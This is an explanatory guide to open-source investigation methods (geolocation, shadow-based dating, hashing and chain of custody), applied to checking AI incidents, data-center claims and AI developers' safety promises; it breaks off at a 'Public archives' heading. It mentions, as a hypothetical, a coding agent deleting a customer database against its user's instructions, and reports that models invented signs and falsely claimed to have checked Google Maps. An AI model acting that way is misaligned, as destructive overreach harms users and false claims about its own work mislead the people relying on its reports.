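# Open-source investigation methods for verifying AI incidents and compliance claims

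## What do open-source investigators do, and which claims about AI could they check?

Open-source investigation means establishing facts from information that anyone can lawfully observe, request or buy, including social media videos, satellite images, company filings, aircraft tracking data and old copies of web pages. The term is unrelated to open-source software licences. Journalists, human rights organisations and prosecutors use these methods mostly to study wars and abuses in places they cannot reach. Investigators can also use them to check claims that an AI system did something harmful, that a data center is what its owner says it is, or that an AI developer keeps its safety promises.

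The definition follows OHCHR and UC Berkeley Human Rights Center's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual from the UN human rights office and a law school centre for people who investigate international crimes. Observing includes reading pages behind a login, provided anyone may register. Buying covers commercial databases, unless the seller deals only with groups such as the police. Requesting means making freedom-of-information requests to public bodies. Information an investigator gets by messaging or interviewing someone is closed-source. Leaked and hacked documents are technically open-source under the Protocol once somebody has posted them, though law or ethics may still forbid their use. This matters when investigating AI developers, because their internal documents often reach the public only through leaks or lawsuits.

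### From war reporting to evidence

Mehandru and Koenig's *ICTs, Social Media, & the Future of Human Rights* traces open-source investigation from newspaper correspondents' dispatches and pictures of the Crimean War of 1853–1856, through American monitoring of foreign broadcasts in the Second World War, to groups such as Bellingcat, a network of citizen journalists that investigated the downing of flight MH17 over Ukraine. Smartphones have greatly increased the amount of footage available. In Articles of War's *Strengthening Atrocity Cases with Digital Open Source Investigations*, Alexa Koenig and Lindsay Freeman note that the Syrian war has produced more hours of video than it has lasted.

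Courts became interested in open-source evidence partly because witness testimony, their usual evidence, was proving unreliable. The prosecutor's office at the International Criminal Court found that someone may have interfered with witnesses in eight of the court's first nine cases. In one of them, against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the judges found nine of 36 witnesses not credible, and Mehandru and Koenig report that intermediaries working for the prosecution may have coached them to lie. Video avoids the problem of witness tampering, but people can still fake or mislabel it. Courts therefore wanted more checking than newsrooms did, along with a chain of custody, which is a record of who held an item, when, and what they did with it. The Berkeley Protocol, released in December 2020 after more than 150 consultations with experts, was written to meet those needs.

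### Six phases, followed through one case

On 5 May 2019, airstrikes hit Kafr Nabl Surgical Hospital in Idlib, Syria. Two brothers died, and the attack endangered about 30 other people. Five years later, survivors filed a case against Russia before the UN Human Rights Committee. McAvoy and Murray (2024), who both worked on the case, describe how it was built in *Russia’s Attack on Kafr Nabl Surgical Hospital*. The work began before the Protocol existed, and they do not use its names for the phases, so the match below is approximate.

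The first phase is online inquiry, which involves searching for new material and monitoring known sources. Under the Protocol, investigators should start from a written question and log their search terms so that others can retrace their search. The Kafr Nabl team, meeting in Berlin in late summer 2019, started from what a legal case would need. The attack had to be plainly illegal, so they looked for strikes on hospitals with no fighters or military targets nearby. They also had to be able to attribute it to Russia, even though the Syrian air force was flying over Syria at the time. They used these criteria to draw up a shortlist.

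Before saving an item, investigators assess whether it is relevant, reliable on its face, likely to vanish and safe to download, and what duties come with holding it. This helps them avoid collecting too much, since prosecutors may later have to review everything an investigation gathered and disclose it to the defence. Removal was a major concern for footage of bombed hospitals, and Syrian Archive, a group that preserves documentation of the war, was already saving such videos quickly. The team also had to assess the case as a whole. The *New York Times* had just published an investigation attributing several hospital attacks to Russia, including the one at Kafr Nabl, partly on the strength of intercepted pilot radio. A University of Essex team then studied the Kafr Nabl footage in depth. The case team waited until it had that evidence before approaching survivors, who would otherwise have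 had to relive the attack for a case that might never proceed.

Collection means capturing an item. Under the Protocol, investigators who want to use an item in court should save at least the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the full page. Good practice is to also save the media file, its metadata, the surrounding comments and a hash, which is a short number computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The Kafr Nabl report eventually drew on 102 pieces of online documentation.

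Preservation keeps the captured copy intact and findable for years. Investigators store an untouched original, work on duplicates, and maintain the chain of custody. By March 2021, Syrian Archive had preserved videos of 410 verified attacks on 270 medical facilities.

Investigators then verify the material by examining the source, the file and the content, and checking whether the three are consistent. Much of the work on content is geolocation (establishing where someone took an image) and chronolocation (establishing when). Syrian Archive found four smoke plumes in the Kafr Nabl footage and estimated where each one rose from by comparing it with landmarks on satellite images. All four estimates overlapped with the hospital and its immediate surroundings. One video appeared to show the moment of impact on the building, which narrowed the location further.

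In the last phase, investigative analysis, investigators draw findings from the checked items. Syrian Archive concluded that at least four separate airstrikes had hit or affected the hospital that day, but it did not conclude that the pilots had aimed at the hospital. Repeated strikes on one place in one day suggest that they were deliberate, though footage of smoke is poor evidence of intent. Investigators also find gaps during analysis and return to the search phase to fill them, so in practice the six phases form a loop.

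### Authenticity, content and responsibility

Investigators ask separately whether an item is authentic, whether it shows what people claim it shows, and who is responsible for the event. They separate these questions because a video can be authentic and still not show what people claim.

An item is authentic if it is what it purports to be, with the origin it appears to have and no undisclosed changes since. A hash can help show that a file has not changed since an investigator collected it, but not what happened to it earlier. For that, the investigator needs provenance, the documented origin of an item and of every change made to it. Provenance online is usually incomplete. An investigator can find the first copy still online, but the file may have passed through private messages before that. An unknown author does not disqualify an item under the Protocol, because there are other ways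 to authenticate it.

A video titled "Syrian Hero Boy" fooled many newsrooms in 2014. It seemed to show a child pulling a girl to safety under gunfire. A BBC reporter said her team could not confirm that it was filmed in Aleppo but that it was "definitely" from Syria. A Norwegian filmmaker had staged it on an old film set in Malta. Checking a file for tampering does little to detect a scene staged with actors. According to Articles of War, the reporters who avoided the mistake were those who declined to run the video because they could not verify its source.

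Attribution, the third question, means establishing who is responsible for the event. (The Protocol also uses the word for tracing a post to its author, which belongs with authenticity.) International lawyers similarly distinguish crime-based evidence, which shows that a crime took place, from linkage evidence, which ties a particular person to it. Linkage evidence is usually much harder to get from public material. In January 2018, students at Berkeley published an open-source study of two attacks in March 2017 on the Syrian town of al-Lataminah. The evidence strongly suggested chemical weapons, according to the summary in Bellingcat's *Chemical Strikes on Al-Lataminah* (2018), which refers only to "the perpetrators". Two years later, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons named the Syrian air force and, for the two sarin attacks it examined, identified the brigade and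 the airbase. OPCW (2020) drew on interviews, laboratory results, munition remnants and information from governments, but still could not establish the specific chain of command behind the orders.

Investigators can sometimes link an attack to whoever carried it out by identifying the weapon. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a school beside a Revolutionary Guard base in Minab, Iran. Daily Sabah's *Probe points at US for airstrike on Iranian school that killed 165* reported that Trevor Ball of Bellingcat placed a three-second clip of a falling munition at a site near the school and identified it as a Tomahawk cruise missile. Only the United States is known to possess Tomahawks in that war. This is strong evidence of who fired the missile, but the clip shows it landing near the school, so somebody still has to connect it with the damage to the school itself. Experts whom the Associated Press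 interviewed did so from satellite images, judging that the school was probably hit in the same rapid sequence of strikes as the base.

### Corroboration

Corroboration is support for a claim from a second source that does not depend on the first. The Associated Press independently confirmed Ball's location for the Minab clip, which is a good check on Ball's reasoning, but both relied on the same footage, which first circulated through Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency. Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) rests partly on 14 verified videos and photographs from the aftermath. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* draws on 28 videos, 30 photographs, more than 30 satellite images and interviews with three people outside the country. These totals should not be added together, because both organisations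 searched online and may well have found many of the same files.

Evidence of different types is less likely to share a hidden source. In Amnesty International's *How we corroborated eyewitness testimony to show Russia carried out unlawful attacks* (2020), researchers checked interviews from north-west Syria against online videos, satellite images and the logs of volunteers who watch for military aircraft. For Kafr Nabl, Syrian Archive's researchers deliberately wrote their report without seeing the witness statements or the expert damage assessments, so close agreement would be unlikely to arise by chance. The case team later compared the findings and saw that the damage analysts, using documents that were never public, had found craters inside the areas where Syrian Archive had placed the smoke. McAvoy and Murray report that possible blood stains in the footage also matched the spot where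 witnesses said a victim had received treatment.

Investigators can also try to disprove a finding. Koenig and Freeman recommend, for example, that someone who thinks a video comes from Aleppo try to prove that it does not. This is partly to guard against the investigator's own bias.

### How much proof is enough

How much proof an open-source finding needs depends on who will act on it. Journalists have no fixed legal threshold for publishing. Pérez de Acha (2026), in *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists*, argues that they should treat an open-source finding as a lead and confirm it by other means before they publish. For example, Bellingcat located an execution site in 2017 where satellite images showed what looked like blood stains, and she would want confirmation from a witness or from someone who had tested the ground. She thinks it is unreasonable to demand a formal chain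 of custody from a reporter on deadline. That seems right, as long as the reporter keeps a good copy of the evidence.

Regulators usually apply a civil standard of proof, which in Britain and the United States generally means that a claim is more likely true than not. They need less evidence to open an inquiry, and many can then order a company to hand over its records, so public evidence may only have to be strong enough to justify an inquiry. International fact-finding bodies commonly look for "reasonable grounds to believe", the standard that the OPCW used in its findings on the Syrian air force.

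A satellite image that amply supports a news story can fall far short of securing a conviction, because a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt of every element of the offence, including what the accused knew or intended. The court must also admit the evidence. International judges generally consider whether an item is relevant and helps to prove something, then weigh that value against any unfairness to the accused. They may still admit a video that was collected carelessly, but they can give it less weight.

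### Three kinds of AI claim

The lower thresholds will often apply to AI, since many of the claims worth checking do not allege a crime. The larger difference from conflict work is in the evidence an event leaves for the public to find.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused harm or broke a limit set for the system. A typical claim would be that a coding agent deleted a company's customer database after its user had told it to change nothing. The trace is digital and sometimes public. It may be a screenshot, an outage that customers noticed, edits in a public code repository, or a transcript (a record of the messages between a user and an AI system, or of the commands an agent ran). Normally only the user or the companies involved have the complete logs. All three questions apply here. Somebody may have invented the transcript or cut the instruction that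 explains the behaviour, and even a complete, genuine transcript doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the developer, the business that deployed the system and the user.

Someone might claim that a new data center campus has 500 megawatts of IT power in operation (the electrical power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads) and that its gas turbines stay within its air permit. Construction on that scale involves cleared land, long roofs, rows of cooling equipment and substations, which satellites can photograph and neighbours can see from the road. It also generates building permits, pollution permits, utility filings and other paperwork, much of which public bodies publish or release on request. The computers are indoors, so satellite photographs don't show them. Investigators also have to work out which company uses the chips, because it may not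 be the one that owns the building.

The third kind of claim concerns safety promises, for instance that a developer finished the dangerous-capability tests it had promised before it released its newest model. The evidence is mostly inside the company, in test results, access logs, meetings and the decision to release the model. Outsiders can read the promise, compare it with earlier versions, and study whatever the developer publishes at release. They may also have public statements from former employees or documents from a lawsuit. They can test the released model too, since access that anyone may buy fits the Protocol's definition of open-source information. But unlike the events in Kafr Nabl, a test inside a company has no bystanders with phones, and much of the public record about it comes from the company whose conduct is in question. The difficulty is judging whether a safety report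 on the developer's own website shows that the tests happened as promised, since nobody is likely to doubt that the report is authentic.

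## How do investigators establish where and when an image was made?

A photograph of a half-built data center supports a claim about a particular company's campus only if someone can show where and roughly when it was taken. The person who posted it may be mistaken or lying, and social media sites usually remove the time and coordinates that a phone saves in the file. Investigators therefore work mostly from what is visible in the picture. Shadows can help with both geolocation (finding the place) and chronolocation (finding the time), since investigators can use them to work out the time if they know the place, or to narrow down the place if they know the time.

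### From a list of features to a place

Geolocation starts with listing everything in the picture that varies from place to place, such as road markings, electricity poles, lettering, roofs, plants and the outline of the hills. Radu Casapu won the 2025 world championship of GeoGuessr, a game in which players locate random Google Street View images. He told Georgia Tech (2026), where he studies planning, that he looks at infrastructure first because it is often the same throughout a country, then at vegetation, landscape and architecture. In one rural scene, a white house with a red hipped roof made him think of Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which fits northern Portugal or Galicia in Spain. He correctly chose Galicia because the flat, wide signposts were of a kind common in Spain but not in Portugal.

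Investigators usually need the exact spot where an image was made, which they find by comparing the relative positions of features with satellite or street-level images. Eliot Higgins, in *Building expertise through UGC verification*, recalls working out this method during the Libyan civil war in 2011, before he founded Bellingcat. A video supposedly showed a tank driving past a mosque in the small town of Tiji. Satellite images showed one major road through the town and one mosque on it, with the minaret, the dome and a nearby wall arranged as in the video. He then checked other details in the rest of the footage from the same camera position. Another video, said to come from Brega, had no large landmark, so he sketched the pattern of streets that the rebel fighters walked along and searched for it in the satellite image of the town.

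The arrangement of features in an image matters more for locating it than the features themselves. Thousands of towns have a minaret, but very few have one on the only main road, with the dome on the same side and a wall at the same distance as in the image.

Then the investigator should try to rule out other sites, and the direction of the sun can help. Youri van der Weide of Bellingcat gives an example in a tutorial republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). A Portuguese speaker had posted a video to Instagram on 22 November 2020 with a timestamp of 4:31 p.m., which matched both the upload time and the clock in Portugal. Van der Weide guessed Lisbon. At that time the sun over Lisbon was low in the southwest. In the video it was over the sea to the right of the camera, so the camera faced south and the water lay to the south. That ruled out everywhere inland or south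 of the Tagus, and most of the estuary northeast of the city. The far bank was not visible, so he looked further west along the coast for a four-lane avenue with a row of palms and an elongated roundabout. He found it in Oeiras within ten minutes.

He was lucky with the avenue, because the default images in Google Maps or Google Earth might not have shown the roundabout, which was newer than the satellite pictures. An investigator who treats a missing feature as proof of a mismatch will sometimes reject the right place. This is an obvious danger at a construction site, where almost everything is new.

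Some places take far longer to locate. After a missile shot down flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, many people, especially in the Russian media, thought that a Ukrainian military video from the day before showed the launcher responsible. Bellingcat needed 19 months to locate the footage, at a base camp south of Izyum, more than 150 kilometres from the crash site. First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17* uses this case to warn against tunnel vision, meaning a fixation on the details inside the frame. Looking into who filmed the clip and what else they posted can be more useful than studying the landscape for another week.

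### The search of Madison County

Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a public database of AI data centers, sometimes has to work in reverse, starting with the name of a county and searching for the building. After reading in the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked at satellite images of a large part of the county and noticed a big area of freshly cleared land. Zooming in, they saw buildings that could be data centers. The design matched that of an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

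Long, flat-roofed buildings on cleared land are often warehouses. To distinguish data centers from them, the researchers look for a combination of cooling equipment (rectangular units with fans on top), a row of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. Amazon's standard design is harder to identify this way because it has no obvious cooling fans outside, so the comparison with Indiana was especially useful.

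The identification seems sound to me, but it depends on both the newspaper's report that Amazon was in the county and the building's resemblance to one in another state. The resemblance would be much weaker evidence in a county where nobody had reported an Amazon site. Data centers also cluster. While looking for one part of Meta's Prometheus project in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI came across Amazon and Microsoft sites it had not known about. A less careful investigator could have attributed one of them to Meta. Permits often settle the matter because they can give an address and an owner.

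Repeated building designs make photographs harder to locate. If a company puts up the same building in Mississippi and Indiana, a close-up of the wall could come from either site. The investigator then has to rely on features that differ between the sites, such as the bend of the access road, the edge of a wood or the position of the substation relative to the halls. A picture of bare soil or server racks may show no such features, in which case the investigator can only report the location as unknown.

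The reference images can also mislead. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) shows a Russian military facility near St Petersburg that someone had covered on Yandex Maps with copied squares of forest. Other providers' images showed buildings and paved areas there. Purchased images can be altered too. In 2013 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported that an aerial photograph he had bought of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands showed trees, fields and invented roads in place of a weapons storage area. Comparing an image with a second provider's takes a few minutes and catches most crude edits.

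### How well can AI models do it?

Many investigators now give a picture to an AI model before doing anything else. To see how well this works, Bellingcat ran 500 tests in June 2025 using 25 of its own holiday photographs, taken on every continent, some with recognisable features and some without. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes the repeat two months later, with 24 models and 20 of the photographs (the other five had by then appeared in an article, so models might have seen them). Bellingcat scored each answer from 0, for no attempt, to 10, for an accurate and specific place such as a neighbourhood or a trail.

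Google's AI Mode did best, ahead of o4-mini-high, the OpenAI model that had won in June. OpenAI's newer GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high. One photograph showed a hotel on the shore at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel just beyond the dunes. Most of the older models had correctly placed it in the Netherlands but named Scheveningen, a seaside town whose Ferris wheel stands on a pier. Two versions of GPT-5 named a beach in France. Only AI Mode identified Noordwijk. Most of the models made something up at some point, and even the best sometimes gave a wrong location with confidence.

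That test used only twenty photographs, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. In September 2026 the developer Anthropic published a much larger test in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*. It gave models 6,000 Flickr photographs with the location tags hidden, and allowed no tools, metadata or image search. A second set of pictures, newer than the models' training data, gave a similar spread of results, so memory of the Flickr collection probably does not explain the scores.

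| Model or group | Median error | Placed within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr players in the top 0.01% (different images) | 151 km | not given |

The human figure is only a rough comparison because it comes from games played on Street View, where players can look around and move. The best models are still clearly very good at locating photographs, but an investigator needs to get within metres, and the best model was more than a kilometre out on about three photographs in four. It is excellent for narrowing down the region, after which the investigator still has to match the photograph to an exact spot.

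The mistakes resemble the one at Noordwijk. In an example from Anthropic, Mythos 5 correctly placed a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town, but Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 got stuck on a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand. Sonnet then settled on Wellington and Opus on Melbourne, which is in Australia. In both cases the models picked a more famous place that shared the most striking feature. Searching for features that do not fit, such as the pier at Scheveningen, would catch this mistake.

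Models' explanations are less reliable than their answers. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning of several models with that of three top GeoGuessr players, including Casapu, who wrote out their reasoning for 500 scenes. The best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) named the correct country 91.2% of the time, compared with 97.3% for Casapu and 90% for the weakest of the three players. *GeoRC* also scored how closely each explanation agreed with an expert's, counting both irrelevant and missed points against it. Experts scored about 57 out of 100 against each other, since people notice different things, and the best model scored about 44. Two small open-weight models did little better than a program that was given the answer and made up evidence for it without seeing the picture.

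Some of the errors would seriously mislead an investigator. Gemini treated a roadside post with an orange reflector as proof that a scene in Czechia was in Germany. Models also described signs that were not there and claimed to have checked a location on Google Maps, which they could not access. A reader could easily mistake that claim for corroboration. James Hays, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech that he thinks the models recognise a place for many reasons at once and then look for evidence to support the guess. If he is right, an investigator should verify every feature a model lists, even when the location is correct.

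Models can still help investigators notice clues. Foeke Postma, who ran the Bellingcat tests, says in Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* that they sometimes identify signs, plants or building styles that he might not recognise immediately. In *GeoAgent*, Mukherjee and Trivedi (2026) found that models were significantly more accurate when they could move through Street View instead of judging a single image. The models were still much better at identifying countries than regions, were biased between richer and poorer parts of the world, and were poor at recovering from a wrong first guess.

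None of these tests focuses on industrial sites, where models may well perform worse. *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,455 photographs from 80 countries, chosen to avoid landmarks and text. When the main clue was architecture, GPT-5-mini guessed within 200 kilometres of the true location 47% of the time. With only landscape or vegetation to go on, even strong models did so less than 40% of the time. A photograph of a newly bulldozed field would give them similarly limited clues.

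### Reading the time from shadows

Once investigators know the place, they can calculate where the sun was at any moment. Its height depends on the latitude, the time of year and the time of day:

sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) · sin(declination) + cos(latitude) · cos(declination) · cos(hour angle)

Elevation is the sun's angle above the horizon. Declination is the latitude at which the sun stands directly overhead at noon, and it moves from 23.44° north at the June solstice to 23.44° south in December. The hour angle is the time before or after solar noon, at 15° per hour. On level ground, the length of a shadow then follows from the height of whatever casts it:

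shadow length = height / tan(elevation)

At an equinox, a 20-metre building at 32.5° north, close to the latitude of Madison County, casts a 16.1-metre shadow at 10:30 solar time, which is about when many imaging satellites pass over. That time is an hour and a half before solar noon, so the hour angle is 22.5°. The declination is zero at an equinox, so the first term disappears and the sine of the sun's elevation is cos(32.5°) × cos(22.5°), or 0.843 × 0.924 = 0.779. The elevation is therefore 51.2°, and dividing the building's height by the tangent of that angle, 1.243, gives the shadow length. The same method works for the solstices.

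| Date | Declination | Sun's elevation | Shadow of a 20 m building |
|---|---|---|---|
| June solstice | +23.44° | 68.2° | 8.0 m |
| Equinox | 0° | 51.2° | 16.1 m |
| December solstice | −23.44° | 30.1° | 34.5 m |

To find the date of a picture, an investigator can measure a shadow in it, work out the sun's elevation, and look for the days on which the sun reached that elevation at the hour the picture was taken.

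A shadow's length usually fits two dates, because the sun's declination climbs from December to June and then falls back through the same values. A 16-metre shadow fits both late March and late September, and a 12-metre shadow fits mid-April and late August. The two dates merge only at the solstices. Leaves, snow or crops may show which date is right, although in Mississippi April and August can both be very green.

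Small errors in the inputs can shift the estimated date by weeks. If the investigator thinks a building is 18 metres high when it is really 20, the date shifts by about nine days at an equinox. The error is much larger in June, because the sun's path hardly changes for weeks around the solstice, and a picture taken on 21 June would seem to come from about 19 May or 25 July. If the investigator instead guesses 22 metres for the June picture, the calculation puts the sun at 70°, which is higher than it ever gets at that place and hour, so the investigator can tell there is a mistake.

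Sloping ground matters most when the sun is low. If the land rises away from the building by 5 metres in every 100, the June shadow shortens by less than 20 centimetres, but the December shadow shortens from 34.5 to 31.8 metres. An investigator who assumed level ground would date the December picture to late November or mid-January. Getting the time of day wrong by half an hour around an equinox also moves the date by about twelve days. Clock time differs from solar time by four minutes for each degree of longitude from the middle of the time zone, the Earth's orbit and tilt add or subtract up to about 16 minutes, and summer time adds an hour.

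This works only if the shadow can be measured. Each pixel in the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites is 10 metres wide, which is longer than the June shadow in the example, so an investigator would need a commercial image. In a photograph taken from the ground, perspective distorts lengths. Bellingcat's *Shadow Finder* explains that a direct measurement works only when the camera is at right angles to the shadow, and that other views need a correction.

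The direction of a shadow is often more useful than its length because investigators don't need to know the height of the object casting it. Direction also distinguishes morning from afternoon, when shadows can have the same length but fall on opposite sides of north. Bellingcat's *Suncalc* describes a website that gives the direction and length of shadows for any place, date and time. Higgins used it on a photograph of a Buk missile launcher in the Ukrainian town of Torez on the day of the MH17 attack. He had already worked out exactly where the camera stood, so he could use a map to find the shadows' direction, and he estimated the time as about 12:30 p.m. Social media sightings of the launcher supported this estimate, as did later interviews with civilians in the town.

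*Shadow Finder* is a guide to a tool of the same name, which investigators can use when they know when an image was made but not where. They enter an object's height, its shadow's length, the date and the time. The tool draws a circle on a world map through every place where the sun was at the right elevation, with a band around it that allows for 20% error. The circle passes through far too many places to identify one, but if someone says a picture comes from Texas and Texas is nowhere near the band, either the place or the time is wrong.

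*Validating the Contextual Information of Outdoor Images for Photo Misuse Detection* (2018) tested an automatic version of this check, which estimates the sun's position from one vertical object and its shadow and compares it with the stated time and place. The method accepted 92.5% of the images with true details and wrongly accepted 8.5% of those with false details. This is accurate enough to help with one suspicious picture, but the method would be a poor filter for large numbers of pictures. If one picture in twenty had a false time or place, a thousand pictures would produce about 46 correct alarms and 71 false ones.

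AI models are much worse at working out when a picture was taken than where. In the tests by Wasi and colleagues, the best model got the time of day right to within an hour for 33.7% of photographs, while geography and geology graduates managed 57.9%. Several models beat the graduates at identifying the country. The models confused sunrise with sunset, which can make the estimate wrong by eleven hours, and tended to guess too late a time for city streets where buildings cut off the shadows. The study did not include the models that did best in Anthropic's test, so the gap may have narrowed. An investigator who knows the location can use the formula instead of a model.

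### Bracketing, weather and upload times

Often the easiest way to date a picture is to find something in it that changed. If a satellite image from 3 March shows a building without a roof, a photograph from the ground that shows the roof must be later than 3 March. If the same photograph shows an empty plot where an image from 2 April shows a substation, it must be earlier than 2 April. This method is called bracketing, and unlike the shadow method it requires no measurement.

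Epoch AI assembles construction timelines by using Sentinel-2 images in this way to date land clearing, the start of building work and the completion of roofs. The images are coarse but free and frequent, and a new roof hundreds of metres long is easy to see. The precision of the dates depends on the gap between usable images, which a cloudy month can widen considerably. Investigators also have to check what a date refers to. Esri's Wayback archive, a popular source of old satellite images, lists its layers by release date, which may be long after the satellite took the picture.

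Bracketing combines well with shadows. If the shadow fits mid-April or late August, and an image from June shows no building, April is impossible.

Regular weather logs from airports and weather stations can narrow the range of possible dates. If an image shows heavy rain and was made sometime in a given month, an investigator can cross off the dry days. I would trust this method more for excluding dates than for confirming them, because a clear sky in a Texas summer fits almost every day. Exclusion can also fail, since a thunderstorm can soak a construction site and miss the airport 30 kilometres away. Snow on the ground is better evidence because it usually covers a wide area and lasts long enough for a satellite to photograph it.

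The upload time of the earliest reliable copy online shows only that a picture existed by then, and the photographer could have taken it years before. The Instagram video from Oeiras could be dated more closely because its own timestamp, its upload time and the low sun all agreed. Websites may also display times in the viewer's own time zone. The Berkeley Protocol, from OHCHR and the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center, advises investigators to save the upload date, time and any geotag when they collect an item, and to record assumptions as assumptions. Treating the upload time as the time of filming is one such assumption.

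That confusion lets old footage pass as new. When researchers writing for Exposing the Invisible examined a drone video of a strike on a militia outpost in Ukraine's Donetsk region, one of their main goals was to establish that it was new, because they had seen several old drone clips circulating in the previous month. Geolocation does not catch an old clip filmed at the claimed location, such as last year's flight over a data center posted as today's. A reverse image search may find an earlier copy, which would prove that the clip is old. If it finds nothing, the footage may be new, or it may be old but previously unpublished. Bracketing is the stronger test, provided that something on the site has changed since the footage was shot.

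Identifying the place shown in an image does not prove that the image is genuine. In March 2026 the *Tehran Times* published before-and-after images of what it called an American radar in Qatar. According to Strick, the German broadcaster DW traced the location to a US naval base in Bahrain and found that the "after" image was AI-generated, although an Iranian attack had damaged the base.

### Events inside software

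Take again the claim that a coding agent deleted a company's customer database. Suppose the owner says this happened at 2:15 on a Tuesday afternoon and posts a photograph of the screen as proof. An investigator might identify the office from the view through the window and confirm the hour from the light on the desk, but the claim could still be false. The agent was probably running on a server elsewhere, perhaps in another country, and a photograph of the office can't show what it did there. The time on the screen comes from a computer the owner controls. If the owner posted a screenshot instead, the investigator wouldn't have the window or desk to examine.

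Bracketing is the one method here that carries over fairly well to AI incidents, because software has visible effects. If customers could load their accounts at 2:10 and got errors from 2:20, something broke in those ten minutes. Dated changes in a public code repository, or two archived copies of a web page, can bracket an event in the same way. But customers would see the same errors whether an AI system or an employee ran the deletion command. To establish which one did, an investigator needs the log of commands and some reason to believe that nobody has edited it.

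## How can a file, web page or post be shown to be unaltered?

A company can rewrite a page on its own website at any time, and readers normally see only the latest version. Suppose that on 3 March an investigator saves a copy of a safety policy page on which an AI developer promises to finish its dangerous-capability tests before every release. In June the developer releases a model without finishing them. The promise has disappeared from the page, and a spokesperson denies it was ever there. Because someone could have added the promise to the investigator's copy, the copy is useful only if other people can check that it hasn't changed since March and have some reason to believe that it matched the website when it was saved.

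### Capturing the page

The investigator should save the page's address, source code and a full-page capture. OHCHR and the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center also recommend recording who made the capture, the computer's IP address and any assumed identity used to log in. The IP address and login identity matter because a website may show different text to visitors in different countries or to people with accounts. The computer should take its time from a network time server, since a wrong clock will misdate every capture. If the developer publishes its policy as a PDF, the investigator should download the file itself, because a screenshot loses any information in the file about its author and editing dates.

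On many sites, scripts fetch the text after the page opens, so the source code may not contain the promise. A full-page screenshot can also miss it if it is in a panel that opens only when clicked. The safest approach is to open every panel, take the screenshot, and also record the whole exchange between browser and server in WARC, a file format that web archives use.

### What a hash proves

The investigator then computes a hash of each saved file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, which programs display as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the policy produces a completely different number. Anyone can run SHA-256 on the file again in June, and if the result matches the one from March, the file has not changed.

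Two different files can in principle have the same hash. Researchers have deliberately produced such pairs for two older methods, MD5 and SHA-1, which is one reason the Berkeley Protocol tells investigators to follow the currently accepted standard. Nobody has published such a pair for SHA-256.

A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since the investigator computed the hash. Before then, the investigator could have used a browser's built-in tools to change "may" to "will" on a web page, then captured and hashed the altered version. Later checks would still produce a match, as they would for an AI transcript doctored before it was hashed. A hash also does not show whether the developer meant what it wrote.

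Two copies of a policy can have different hashes even if their wording is identical. People who save the same web page a minute apart will often get different hashes because the page contains a visitor number or an advertisement that changes each time, so they have to compare the text. Opening a document and saving it again can also change its hash without changing a word, which is one reason to work only on duplicates.

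### Keeping the copies and the log

The OHCHR and the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center repeat the usual advice to keep at least three copies on at least two types of storage, with one copy in a different place. Storage media decay, so someone should regularly recompute the hashes of a random sample of files. If one copy no longer matches its recorded hash, the others will probably still be intact.

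The chain-of-custody log should record each time someone transfers, copies or opens the item. But whoever keeps the log could edit an old entry unnoticed. A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one.

In a toy version that can be worked out by hand, each log entry has a code number. Each entry's result is calculated by adding its code to the previous result, squaring the total, and keeping the last three digits.

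| Log entry | Code | Honest log | After someone changes the first code to 413 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page captured | 412 | 412² = 169,744 → 744 | 413² = 170,569 → 569 |
| Copied to a second drive | 87 | (744 + 87)² = 690,561 → 561 | (569 + 87)² = 430,336 → 336 |
| Opened by an analyst | 230 | (561 + 230)² = 625,681 → 681 | (336 + 230)² = 320,356 → 356 |

Changing the first entry alters every later result, so a person who knows only the final number, 681, can tell that something is wrong. This toy version is easy to cheat, however, because a first code of 588 also gives 744. A forger could replace 412 with 588 and leave the rest of the chain intact. Real systems use a hash function such as SHA-256 to prevent this.

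Even with a strong hash, the person who keeps the log can change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. To make such changes detectable, the investigator can regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as a lawyer at another organisation, who can later check whether the entries up to that point still produce the same hash. A hash chain can't reveal an access that nobody logged, so it is better for the storage system to make the entries automatically.

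### Getting an independent date

The investigator's own clock is weak evidence of when a copy was made, because the investigator can set it to any date. A trusted timestamp uses a third party's clock instead. The investigator sends the file's hash, but not the file itself, to a time-stamping authority, which adds the current time, signs the hash and time together with its private key, and returns the result. Anyone can later hash the file, check that the hash matches the one in the timestamp, and verify the signature with the authority's public certificate.

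In the example, a timestamp from 3 March would prove that the file existed by that date, so the investigator could not have written the promise into it in June, after the release. The file could be older than the timestamp. It could also be a forgery, but the forger would have had to prepare it three months before any dispute. Forgery is less plausible in a routine capture of a policy page than in one made during a scandal.

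An ordinary recording of an encrypted web session does not prove to a third party what the server sent. The browser and the server share the keys that protect the text they exchange, so the visitor could have produced a convincing record of the session without the server. The padlock in the browser's address bar means only that the browser has checked the site's identity and has an encrypted connection to it.

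### Public archives

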